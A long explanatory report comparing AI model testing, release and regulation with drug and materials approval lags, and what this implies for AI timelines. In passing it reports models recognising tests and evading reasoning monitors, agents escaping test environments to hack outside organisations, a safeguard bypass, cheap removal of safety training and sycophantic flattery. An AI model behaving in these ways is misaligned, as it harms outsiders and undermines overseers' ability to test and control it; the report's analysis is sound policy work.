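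Frequent releases also leave less time for long tests. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November, with another version in between. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about ten weeks after GPT-6 Astra. If a developer finishes a new version every two and a half months, it will have finished two more by the end of a seven-month test.

A small update to a model may need less testing, just as a wing that closely resembles an earlier one does. But the version number is a poor guide to the size of the change. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra finished a hacking test in about a third of the time GPT-6 Astra took.

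### A test that took five months to build

AISI's Zero Energy test is a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted route in. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). AISI then tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra in four days.

| Model | Runs in which it broke into the network | Median time | Median cost |
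|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical", but they do not show how often an attack using the public version would succeed against a real company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards (AISI, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. AISI published the results on 1 December, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra.

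Twelve successes in 12 runs give 95% confidence that the model succeeds at least 78% of the time under the same conditions. Showing that failures are very rare takes far more runs. By the formula for robotaxi deaths, a tester needs about 3,000 runs without a failure to show that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median time and cost, 3,000 runs would cost about $500,000, and 1,000 copies working at once would finish them in about two days. A drug company that wants a year of safety data on 3,000 patients must wait at least a year.

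But the copies are identical, and all 3,000 runs would use the same simulated network, so they could not reveal a failure that happens only in another setting. Similarly, testing more drugs aimed at the wrong target doesn't lead to an approval.

### One model, two levels of access

In April 2026 Anthropic judged its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, too good at hacking to release to everyone. AISI had found that it was the first model to finish a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. About 150 organisations received the model through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing security flaws (TechSpot, *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted*, 2026).

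Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic at first thought no existing safeguards were good enough to release a Mythos-level model to the public, but released one less than three months later. It had doubled the number of people working on the safeguards in the month before the launch. The public version, Fable 5, used the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5. If a safeguard flagged a request, a weaker model answered it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) estimates that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, sometimes because a safeguard had flagged a harmless request.

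Three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on both models. Officials had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. It trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it. Access returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

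The danger may have been small. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found. The company had an obvious interest in showing this, although CAISI agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were very strong. The new classifier also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

A drug company could not have made such a repair in 19 days. If a drug damages the liver, chemists have to design a different molecule, which has to go through trials from the beginning. An AI developer can keep the model, change a safeguard and rerun the tests, so a failed test causes a much shorter delay than a failed drug trial.

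Anthropic now releases the public and restricted versions together. In November 2026 it launched Fable 5.2 for all users and Mythos 5.2 for organisations that apply for access (Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anthropic sends many questions about biology and computer security to older Claude models unless the user has passed a check (Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*). The general release is no longer late, but biologists without approval may have to wait for some of the abilities that matter most to them.

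Restricting a model gives defenders time to fix flaws before attackers get something similar. How much time depends partly on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Anyone can run and alter an open-weight model because its weights, the numbers it learned in training, are public. In hacking tests in 2025, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind, and AISI later found a smaller gap. AISI's comparison came before the large improvement in Mythos Preview, so the gap may have grown again.

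### Harms that take time to appear

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and ChatGPT started flattering users and endorsing their bad ideas. The company's automated tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good, although some expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it. ChatGPT's millions of users had quickly exposed a problem that the tests missed, and the company could replace the model for all of them at once.

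Harms that develop more slowly, such as emotional dependence, are harder to detect. In 2025 researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. The heaviest users ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, but the researchers did not set how much each person used it, so lonely people may have used it more. Running more copies of the model would not have shortened the trial, and it will take five years to find out how five years of using a chatbot affects a child.

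If a company replaces its model every two and a half months, a one-year study of a chatbot ends about five versions after the one it began with. Drug researchers don't have this problem, because the drug doesn't change between testing and sale. AI developers could measure something quicker, such as how a model responds to simulated lonely users. But they would first need long studies to show that this predicts real harm, much as osteoporosis researchers had to show that bone density predicts fractures.

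A company can correct a harm it discovers after release only if it still controls the model. Anthropic could shut off Fable 5 for every user, but Meta could not have done the same with Llama 2, whose weights it released in July 2023. Later that year, Simon Lermen and colleagues removed most of the safety training from the largest Llama 2 model for less than $200. A drug company can ask pharmacies to return its pills, but people can keep copying released weights indefinitely. The case for long tests before release is therefore stronger for open-weight models than for models a company runs on its own computers.

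### Why testing may get harder

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to do it. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate. METR's original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less (METR, *February 2026 progress report*). By early 2026 the best models could do most of them, which made estimates of their time horizons very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

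METR has since added longer tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. Preparing longer tasks also takes a lot of expert time. If two experts do each of 50 tasks, and each task takes 32 hours, the work takes 3,200 hours, which twenty experts could finish in four weeks. But if each task took six months, METR would wait six months for its first human result, however many experts it hired.

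AI could in principle help write the tests. METR asked models to design new tests, but its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Another problem is that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Nolan reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* (October 2025) that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often did so. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to this recognition, the model behaved somewhat worse. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, so checks like the one METR relied on for GPT-5 may be becoming less reliable.

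Regulators have had this problem with cars. From 2008 to 2015 Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Researchers discovered the difference by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, whereas AI developers are trying to prevent such behaviour. But the remedy may be similar, because watching a model in real use gives evidence that a recognisable test cannot. Developers can collect that evidence only after release, or during a limited release.

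Outside evaluators also depend on the companies for information. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because the evidence might help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but other researchers cannot check most of the reasoning. The FDA also sees data that drug companies keep from the public, but unlike METR, it can refuse to let the product go on sale.

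### Chips, power and buildings

Copying a finished model takes about as long as copying any other very large file, so AI developers avoid graphene's quality problems. But every answer uses chips and electricity. In February 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-4.5 only for subscribers who paid $200 a month because it had run out of graphics chips, according to its chief executive, Sam Altman. Subscribers who paid $20 got it about a week later.

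Building more capacity takes much longer than a week. The table combines company announcements and news reports with estimates from the International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025).

| Project | Count starts | Count ends | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's data centre in Memphis | Work begins in an existing factory, 2024 | First 100,000 chips running | 0.3 |
| OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas | Construction begins, June 2024 | First chips arrive, June 2025 | 1 |
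| Typical data centre | Start of the project | Operation | 2 to 3 |
| TSMC's first chip factory in Arizona | Construction begins, 2021 | Mass production, late 2024 | About 3.5 |
| Large data centre in northern Virginia | Request for a grid connection | Connection | Up to 7 |
| New power line in a rich country | Start of the project | Operation | 4 to 8 |

xAI completed one of the fastest projects by starting in an existing building and using gas turbines, many of them on trailers, while it waited for more power from the grid. Other companies have copied this, but by 2025 the makers of large turbines were booked several years ahead. The International Energy Agency found that waiting times for transformers and cables had roughly doubled in three years, and that about a fifth of planned data centres were at risk of delay.

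These lags do not delay a model's first release, because a data centre can run any model. When OpenAI finished GPT-6.2 Astra, it could use chips that had been running GPT-6 Astra the day before. A drug company often has to build or adapt a production line for each new drug, and if it waits for the trial results before starting, patients get the drug later. AI companies order buildings and power years before they know which model will run there, much as governments paid for vaccine factories in 2020 before the trials had ended.

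The shortage instead limits how many people can use a model and how much work it can do for them. More efficient software can partly relieve the shortage without new construction. Fable 5.2 produces text up to 30% faster than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic charges 20% less for it. But if demand grew tenfold within a year, gains of that size would meet only a small part of the increase, and companies would need chips and power they had ordered well before demand rose.

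## Approval and conformity assessment rules for AI

A rule delays AI mainly when it makes a company wait for someone else before release. In late 2026 a company could release a frontier model in the United States or the European Union without anyone's permission. But it needed permission to sell American hospitals software that detects strokes on brain scans, or to open a chatbot to the Chinese public.

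Disclosure rules only require a company to publish information or send it to an authority. Under self-assessment, the company checks its own product against the legal requirements and records the result. Other rules require an outside body to check the product. Pre-deployment approval is the strictest, because the company may not release the product until an authority agrees.

| Before release | Where the rule applies | Time it adds |
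|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Frontier models in California, general-purpose models in the EU | Almost none |
| Self-assessment | Most high-risk AI systems in the EU, from December 2027 | As long as the company's own checks take |
| Assessment by an outside body | Some biometric systems in the EU, from December 2027, and AI in medical devices and some other products, from August 2028 | Unknown, but 13 to 18 months has been common for EU medical devices |
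| Permission from an authority | AI medical devices in the United States | Usually 4 to 6 months |
| Permission from an authority | Public generative AI services in China | Several months |

### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires only high-risk systems to undergo a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets the legal requirements before it goes on sale. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, such as ranking job applicants, marking exams or identifying faces. Others are high-risk because they are part of a product, such as a medical device, that already needs an outside check under EU safety law.

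A company that wants to sell software for ranking job applicants first decides whether the software is high-risk. Software that ranks people is not exempt, though a program that only performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting applications by date, may be. The company then has to manage the risks, check its training data for bias, keep logs and make sure a person can oversee the results. It describes all this in technical documentation and sets up a quality management system, a set of written procedures for designing, testing and correcting the product.

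Next, the company checks its own documentation and procedures against the Act. If they meet the requirements, it signs a declaration, registers the software in an EU database and starts selling, without having to wait for a reply from any authority. The company can do much of this work while engineers are still building the product, so it may lose little time if it is well organised.

A company that sells facial recognition may need an outside assessor, called a notified body. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, the company can assess itself only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or similar official specifications. Harmonised standards are technical standards that the EU accepts as evidence of compliance.

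Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body reviews a company's quality management system and then its technical documentation, with full access to the training data if needed. It can ask for more tests or run its own, and if other checks are insufficient, it can examine the trained model itself. It then issues a certificate or explains its refusal, and it audits the company periodically afterwards. If the training data do not meet the requirements, the company has to retrain the model before applying again. The annex sets no time limit for these steps.

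AI in a medical device or a lift goes through the assessment that the product already needs, with the AI requirements added. This avoids a second procedure, but *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) argues that it leads to poor judgments of risk. Whether the AI counts as high-risk depends on how an older law classifies the product, and the people who wrote that law usually had other dangers in mind. No AI Act assessment currently applies to cars.

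A company needs a new assessment when it substantially modifies a high-risk system. If the system keeps learning after sale, changes that the company described in its original documentation do not require a new assessment.

### Late standards and too few assessors

The European Union's rules for high-risk uses of AI were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in products from 2 August 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Its stated reasons include delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities.

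The European Commission asked Europe's standards organisations for the standards for high-risk AI systems in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, nearly three and a half years after the request, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated). The others were still in development.

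Governments were late too. The EU's 27 members had until August 2025 to name two kinds of authority, one to appoint notified bodies and one to supervise the market. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that follows the Act, found that only nine had named both by 17 June 2026.

So far these failures have delayed the rules but not the products. A company can sell recruitment software today without the assessment. But once the rules apply, a shortage of assessors will hold up every product that needs an assessment. Europe has already had this problem with medical devices. After stricter rules took effect in 2021, many notified bodies took 13 to 18 months to issue a certificate, and in 2023 the EU had to give makers of older devices several more years to comply.

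Team-NB, the association of medical-device notified bodies, expects something similar with AI. It thought countries might not be able to start appointing notified bodies under the Act until early 2027, which would leave less than two years to appoint them and assess the devices. As a stopgap, the Omnibus lets many existing product assessors check AI as well, but they have to apply for a full appointment by 28 January 2028. The association's members would do this work and have an interest in generous deadlines, but the medical device rules did lead to much the same problems as it fears for AI.

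If the remaining standards are not ready by December 2027, and the Commission has not issued specifications to replace them, biometric companies can't assess their own systems and will all need a notified body to do it.

Companies can avoid some of the delay by selling early. A high-risk system put on the market before the rules apply needs no assessment unless its design changes significantly. This gives companies a reason to keep an old version even when a better one could replace it, just as aircraft makers have a reason to keep a resin that is already qualified.

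In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the high-risk requirements excessive and complains that the Omnibus only postponed them. The postponement removes up to 16 months of possible delay but does not shorten the assessments.

### General-purpose models and the first investigations

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Since August 2025 their developers have had to document the models and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models also have to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Many have signed a code of practice, promising to send the Commission's AI Office a safety report by the time they release a model.

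A developer can release the model without waiting for the AI Office to answer, so none of this is prior approval. The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model and restrict its sale, and the Commission can fine the developer up to 3% of yearly sales. These powers matter mostly after release, although the threat of a fine may make a developer test more carefully beforehand.

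The first cases concern incidents that happened before release. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and a model that Anthropic was testing got into the systems of three outside organisations. Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the replies.

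The companies may have a good defence, because the Act exempts research. Some lawyers argue that testing an unreleased model is research and therefore outside the Commission's authority. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

The lawyers' reading fits the way product safety law normally works, since a faulty toaster in a laboratory harms no customers. But these agents harmed organisations that had nothing to do with the tests. The exemption also does not cover testing "in real world conditions", although neither company meant its test to reach the real world. It is unclear how far the Act applies to a model before release, and a court may have to decide.

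### AI medical devices in the United States

The FDA has approved AI products for decades, so its record is the best evidence of how long approval takes for software. By July 2025 it had authorised about 1,250 medical devices that use AI, roughly three quarters of them in radiology.

More than 95% of the AI devices the FDA has authorized came through 510(k) clearance, in which the company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA aims to decide within 90 days, but this excludes time the company spends answering questions, so clearance for an AI device usually takes four to six months. For a new kind of device with low or moderate risk, the company can use the De Novo route, which has a target of 150 days. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which AI devices have rarely needed. It requires much stronger evidence and has a target of 180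 days or more.

IDx-DR was the first device the FDA authorised to make a diagnosis without a doctor interpreting the image. It detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The company tested it on 900 patients at ten clinics and compared its results with those of expert graders. The device identified 87% of the patients who had the disease and cleared 90% of those who did not. The FDA authorised it in April 2018, three months after the company applied.

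A drug for the same disease would need a much longer trial, because researchers would have to wait to see whether patients kept their sight. A diagnostic program has to detect a disease the patient already has, so its trial can end soon after the last photograph. Devices also pass FDA review quickly because the agency requires less evidence for them. A company can often get 510(k) clearance by testing its software on stored scans, without showing that patients live longer or recover better when doctors use it.

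Updates used to be a bigger problem than the first clearance. A company that improved its software twice a year and waited five months for each clearance would spend ten months of every year waiting. In December 2022 Congress let the FDA approve planned changes in advance. In its application, the company lists the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and what result counts as a pass. It might plan to retrain the software on images from a new brand of scanner. If the new version passes, the company can release it without another application.

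Such a plan works because the company knows what the software is for and can say what a better version would do. The developer of a frontier model often learns what a new version can do only by testing it, and so could not list the changes in advance.

### Registration in China

Since August 2023, companies in China have had to register a generative AI service before opening it to the public if it could influence public opinion. In practice, the rule covers almost any general chatbot. The company tests the model, reports the results to the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China and waits for the national office to agree. By the end of March 2025, the agency had registered 346 services. Apps that use an already registered model go through a simpler local procedure.

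Chinese officials use a numerical pass mark, which Western regulators of frontier models lack. Under technical requirements from 2024, the company must put at least 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample of permitted ones. Many of these questions concern politics. The process tests for what the government most wants to control, but it is a poor measure of catastrophic risk because a model could pass and still be good at hacking.

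A small team could mark 1,000 answers in a few days. Most of the wait comes from officials' checks and from companies having to guess why their models failed. An employee at an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that its model had failed the first time for unclear reasons, and that the whole process took months. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie in March 2023 and opened it to everyone on 31 August, five and a half months later. Much of that wait was for the rules, which took effect only two weeks before the public release.

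Approval can also take longer for reasons unrelated to safety. Apple introduced its AI features in the United States in October 2024 and needed a Chinese partner, Alibaba, to offer them in China. In June 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Chinese regulator was holding up the companies' application amid the trade dispute with the United States.

Registration has not stopped Chinese companies from building strong models. It applies to services for the public in mainland China, so a company can train a model, use it internally and offer it abroad while registration is pending.

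### Frontier models in the United States

No American law requires approval for a frontier model. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The state cannot block a release, so a company with its report ready does not have to wait.

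A similar law in New York takes effect in January 2027 and allows only 72 hours for reporting incidents. The version the legislature first passed would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated a text closer to California's.

The federal government tests some models before release, but only by agreement with the companies. It can also act after release, as it did in June 2026, when its export controls led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 for 19 days, which was longer than some documented testing periods before release.

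In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill to create an AI testing programme at the Department of Energy. Developers of the most advanced AI could not release it without taking part, and would have to pay at least $1 million for each day of a violation. The bill did not set a score that a model had to reach.

Anthropic had been circulating its own draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October 2026. Under that draft, the government could block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and evaluators would not need a licence. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Anthropic promised to rewrite the part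 on state laws.

A drug company has to show that its product works before selling it. The draft's requirement for a court finding would instead put the burden of proof on the government, which would have to show that an AI product was about to cause a disaster. Such proof seldom exists before release, and the developer would hold most of the evidence. The draft would therefore delay ordinary releases very little, and it might not stop a dangerous one in time.

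Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Bills not passed by then lapse, and their sponsors must reintroduce them. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) says strong AI legislation is much more likely than before, but it would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses. Even a law passed in 2027 would probably need time to take effect, since an agency would have to hire evaluators and decide what to test.

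### The case for drug-style approval

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, made a detailed case for FDA-style oversight of AI in *Safe before sale* (2023). It proposed that developers of the most powerful models give a regulator evidence during development and get its approval before release, and that the regulator monitor the models afterwards. Developers would have to show that their models were safe enough, because they know far more about them than anyone else.

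Approval requirements also give companies a reason to produce evidence. Drug makers got much better at running trials after the 1962 law required proof of benefit. AI developers might put similar effort into safety tests if they could not sell a model without them. Approval is most valuable when nobody can undo a release, as with open-weight models.

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who wrote a history of the FDA's power, and Carson Ezell argue that simply copying drug approval would work poorly for frontier AI. They think better testing methods could solve some of the problems.

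One of their objections is that the product is hard to define. A drug is a fixed molecule, but a developer can change an AI model's training, safeguards or tools within days, and other companies build products on the model. A regulator that treats every change as a new product will have to review the same model repeatedly, while one that approves a whole family of models at once may miss an important change. Advance plans for changes, like those for medical devices, would help with routine updates but not with new abilities.

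Regulators also have no agreed endpoint for whether a model is safe, whereas they can judge a cancer drug by whether it helps patients live longer. Carpenter and Ezell point out that nobody can estimate the probability of some possible harms. A regulator could set a limit on a surrogate, such as success at simulated hacking, but would then have to show that the surrogate predicts real harm. It took 12 years to show this for bone density as a predictor of fractures.

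Harm can also occur before the regulator decides whether to approve a system. An unapproved drug endangers mainly the volunteers in its trials, whereas the agents that escaped in the summer of 2026 attacked outsiders before the question of selling them arose. Thieves could steal a model that is waiting for approval. A rule that applies only at release would not prevent such attacks or thefts.

Capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees, is a risk in any approval system. It may be worse in AI because a handful of companies employ many of the people who understand frontier models, and an agency would have to hire from those companies. Large companies can also withstand a slow procedure better than small ones. When OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested a licensing agency to the US Senate in 2023, critics suspected that he wanted to keep out competitors. Europe has a related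 problem, because companies choose and pay the notified bodies that assess them.

How much delay is worth accepting depends on the danger. Let *p* be the chance that a model would cause a catastrophe if released, *q* the chance that a review would prevent it, *H* the cost of the catastrophe and *C* the cost of the delay. If nothing else matters, the review is worthwhile when

*p* × *q* × *H* > *C*.

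If the delay costs $5 billion, a catastrophe would cost $5 trillion and the review would prevent half of such catastrophes (*q* = 0.5), the review is worthwhile when the probability of catastrophe, *p*, is above 0.2%. Informed people's estimates of *p* differ by far more than a factor of ten, and *q* is just as uncertain because there is no good endpoint to test for. An agency with weak tests could therefore impose the full cost of the delay and prevent very few catastrophes.

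A review of the same length would also matter more for AI than for drugs. The FDA's median review of 266 days is a small part of a drug's path to patients, but a company working at OpenAI's recent pace would finish nearly four versions of a model in that time.

### Would a rule on release slow down the laboratories?

An AI developer can use an unreleased model to write code, run experiments and help train its successor, whereas a drug company can't use an unapproved drug to discover the next one. Anthropic, for example, had Mythos Preview for its own work while the public waited for Fable 5. If approval took six months, developers could still use the new model during that time.

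The public would be six months behind, which could be a large gap. If the length of task that the best model can do doubles every four months, the best public model could do tasks only about a third as long as the best model inside a laboratory. But both would improve at the same rate, so the rule would delay the public's progress by six months without slowing it.

Approval could still slow development indirectly. Developers use sales to pay for chips, and they learn about a model's faults from its users. A long wait would delay both the income and the feedback, and investors might put less money into products that a regulator could refuse. The wait would have less effect on a company with large savings, or one that could sell its older models in the meantime. The effect also depends on how much of the research AI does. If an unreleased model made its developer's researchers much faster,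 the gap between the developer's best models and those available to the public could widen even with lower sales.

To slow the laboratories directly, a law would have to apply to training or internal use. California has taken a small step in this direction by requiring large developers to regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, but the state can't stop that use. Whether European law could slow the laboratories directly depends partly on the research exemption. If the Commission can punish OpenAI and Anthropic for what happened in their tests, developers may have to build stronger barriers around a model before they let it act on its own, which could delay internal work.

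## What drug and material lags imply for AI timelines

The forecasting argument from drugs and materials has three premises and a conclusion:

1. New drugs and materials have usually taken ten years or more to get from a first demonstration to ordinary use, even when they worked and people wanted them.
2. The causes of those lags apply to AI about as strongly.
3. AI cannot transform the economy until people and companies ordinarily use it for much of their work.
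4. Transformative AI is therefore probably decades away.

The claim that past lags were long holds well for drugs but less well for materials, since neodymium magnets went from discovery to commercial production in two years. The claim that transformation requires ordinary use is nearly true by definition. The argument therefore depends mostly on whether AI shares the causes of delay.

Applying a lag of 10 to 20 years to AI also requires a starting date. If the lag began in 2012, when the neural network AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, it ends between 2022 and 2032, or between 2030 and 2040 if it began with GPT-3 in 2020. Anyone who uses this range to predict several more decades has to assume that the lag has not begun because nobody has yet demonstrated the AI that matters.

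### Two dates

The capability date is when AI can do the work, and the transformation date is when its use has changed the economy. Forecasters often give one of these dates without saying which. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* defines transformative AI by its effects, such as making half of all people permanently unemployable or doubling the rate of technological progress. Many other forecasts are about what AI will be able to do in tests.

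Approval rules and qualification tests mostly affect the transformation date, because they apply once there is something to approve or test. Waiting for physical results can also delay the capability date if developers need those results to improve the AI. A company that wants AI to predict which drugs will work needs data from patients, and Waymo needed years of driving to encounter rare situations. But a computer can check most code and proofs, so the main physical limits on AI for programming and mathematics are chips and electricity.

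### The case for long lags

In 2021 Matthew Barnett, who later worked at the research group Epoch AI, gave three reasons to expect long AI timelines: most technologies take decades to spread after their invention, people overestimate how general each advance in AI is, and regulation could slow AI as it slowed nuclear power. He found it hard to see how transformative AI could arrive within 50 years. Critics replied that the same reasoning would apply to smartphones or almost any other technology. Some thought deployment and regulation justified adding about five years to a forecast.

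Two years later, Barnett had moved to medium timelines and no longer agreed with parts of the argument about generality, but still thought people underrated regulation. An unofficial *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* lists Barnett's median date for US economic growth above 5% a year as 2035 to 2040. It lists 2055 to 2060 for Ege Erdil, who was also at Epoch AI then.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly that AI's effects are likely to take decades because companies have to reorganise around it, as factories did around electricity. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor, and much more when they rebuilt their factories with a small motor on each machine. *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* estimates that electricity took up to forty years to spread,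 but predicts that AI will spread faster. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that people can try AI without using it much. In August 2024, nearly 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

Narayanan and Kapoor think slow deployment also delays the date when AI becomes capable of a task. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* explains that they expect developers to learn from real use, so each round of progress has to wait until people have widely adopted the last one. Self-driving cars fit this description well, but in mathematics AI went from school problems to research-level proofs without waiting for departments to reorganise around it.

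Regulation plays a smaller part in this case than the comparison with drugs suggests. Narayanan notes in slides for the World Bank that regulation can encourage the spread of a technology as well as hinder it, and Europe's ban on lead spread the use of lead-free solder.

*The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) hardly relies on regulation. Erdil's median was about 20 years until AI can do all remote work, with a 30% chance of it happening within ten. The estimate starts from the wages of everyone in the world who could work remotely, roughly $20 trillion a year. If the chip maker NVIDIA's revenue kept growing at its average rate, it would reach that level in seven or eight years. But fast growth usually slows, as it did for internet companies, whose revenue doubled every year in the 1990s and grew ten times more slowly after the dotcom crash.

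Erdil expects the growth rate to fall by about 30% with each doubling, so each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the last. At a steady one doubling a year, seven doublings take seven years. If the first takes a year and the rest slow as Erdil expects, they take about 24 years, which delays the date by about 17 years.

AI companies' sales have not slowed in this way so far. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. These companies started from a much smaller base than NVIDIA, so the figures don't refute Erdil, but they are evidence against an early slowdown.

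### Growth models with bottlenecks

The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* describes a hypothetical kind of research that consists of summarising papers and pipetting fluids into test tubes. If AI does all the summarising, a person still has to do the pipetting before the next paper can be produced. Some economists think the whole economy is limited in this way by the tasks that AI can't do.

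How much the slow tasks matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which measures how well more of one task can make up for a shortage of another. When *σ* is zero, extra summaries are useless without extra pipetting. When it is one or above, unlimited output from some tasks is enough for unlimited output overall. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) use a value below one in their growth model. Human labour improves slowly, so the tasks that still need it, which Jones calls "weak links", hold back growth even when AI automates both production and research.

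Suppose AI supplies unlimited amounts of the tasks that made up a share *a* of the economy, and nothing else changes. In a standard model with *σ* below one, output can rise at most by a factor of

(1 − *a*)^(−*σ*/(1 − *σ*)).

When *σ* is 0.5, this is 1/(1 − *a*), the same ceiling as in Amdahl's law. Erdil's figures imply that remote work makes up 27.6% of American output, because remote jobs earn 46% of wages and wages are about 60% of output.

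| Elasticity | Maximum output if AI does all remote work | Maximum output if AI does 90% of all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.1 times | 2.2 times |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 10 times |
| 0.8 | 3.6 times | 10,000 times |

A 1.4-fold rise is far smaller than the one the industrial revolution brought. But spread over ten years, it would add about three percentage points to annual growth, lifting the American rate to around 5%. The true gain would probably be larger, because displaced workers could move to the tasks that AI can't do.

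The ceiling also rises as AI takes over more tasks. According to Bazzichi and colleagues, Tom Davidson and others (2026) found that growth can accelerate without limit despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model that users can run with their own assumptions, also allows growth to accelerate despite bottlenecks and the cost of expanding capital quickly. But *GATE* leaves out the availability and quality of data, which slow trials limit in medicine, so it can't be used to estimate how much a shortage of patient data would slow AI in that field.

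The models therefore support either side, depending on *σ* and on how quickly the automated share rises. Estimates of *σ* for work that AI has not yet automated are little better than guesses.

### AI research without patients

AI companies can improve AI without clinical trials or materials testing. A researcher can change a training method, train a model with it and often see the result within days. If AI can do this work, it can help build its successor, which can then help build the next one. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, predicts that this loop will begin within two to ten years and make forecasts based on AI's present limits irrelevant.

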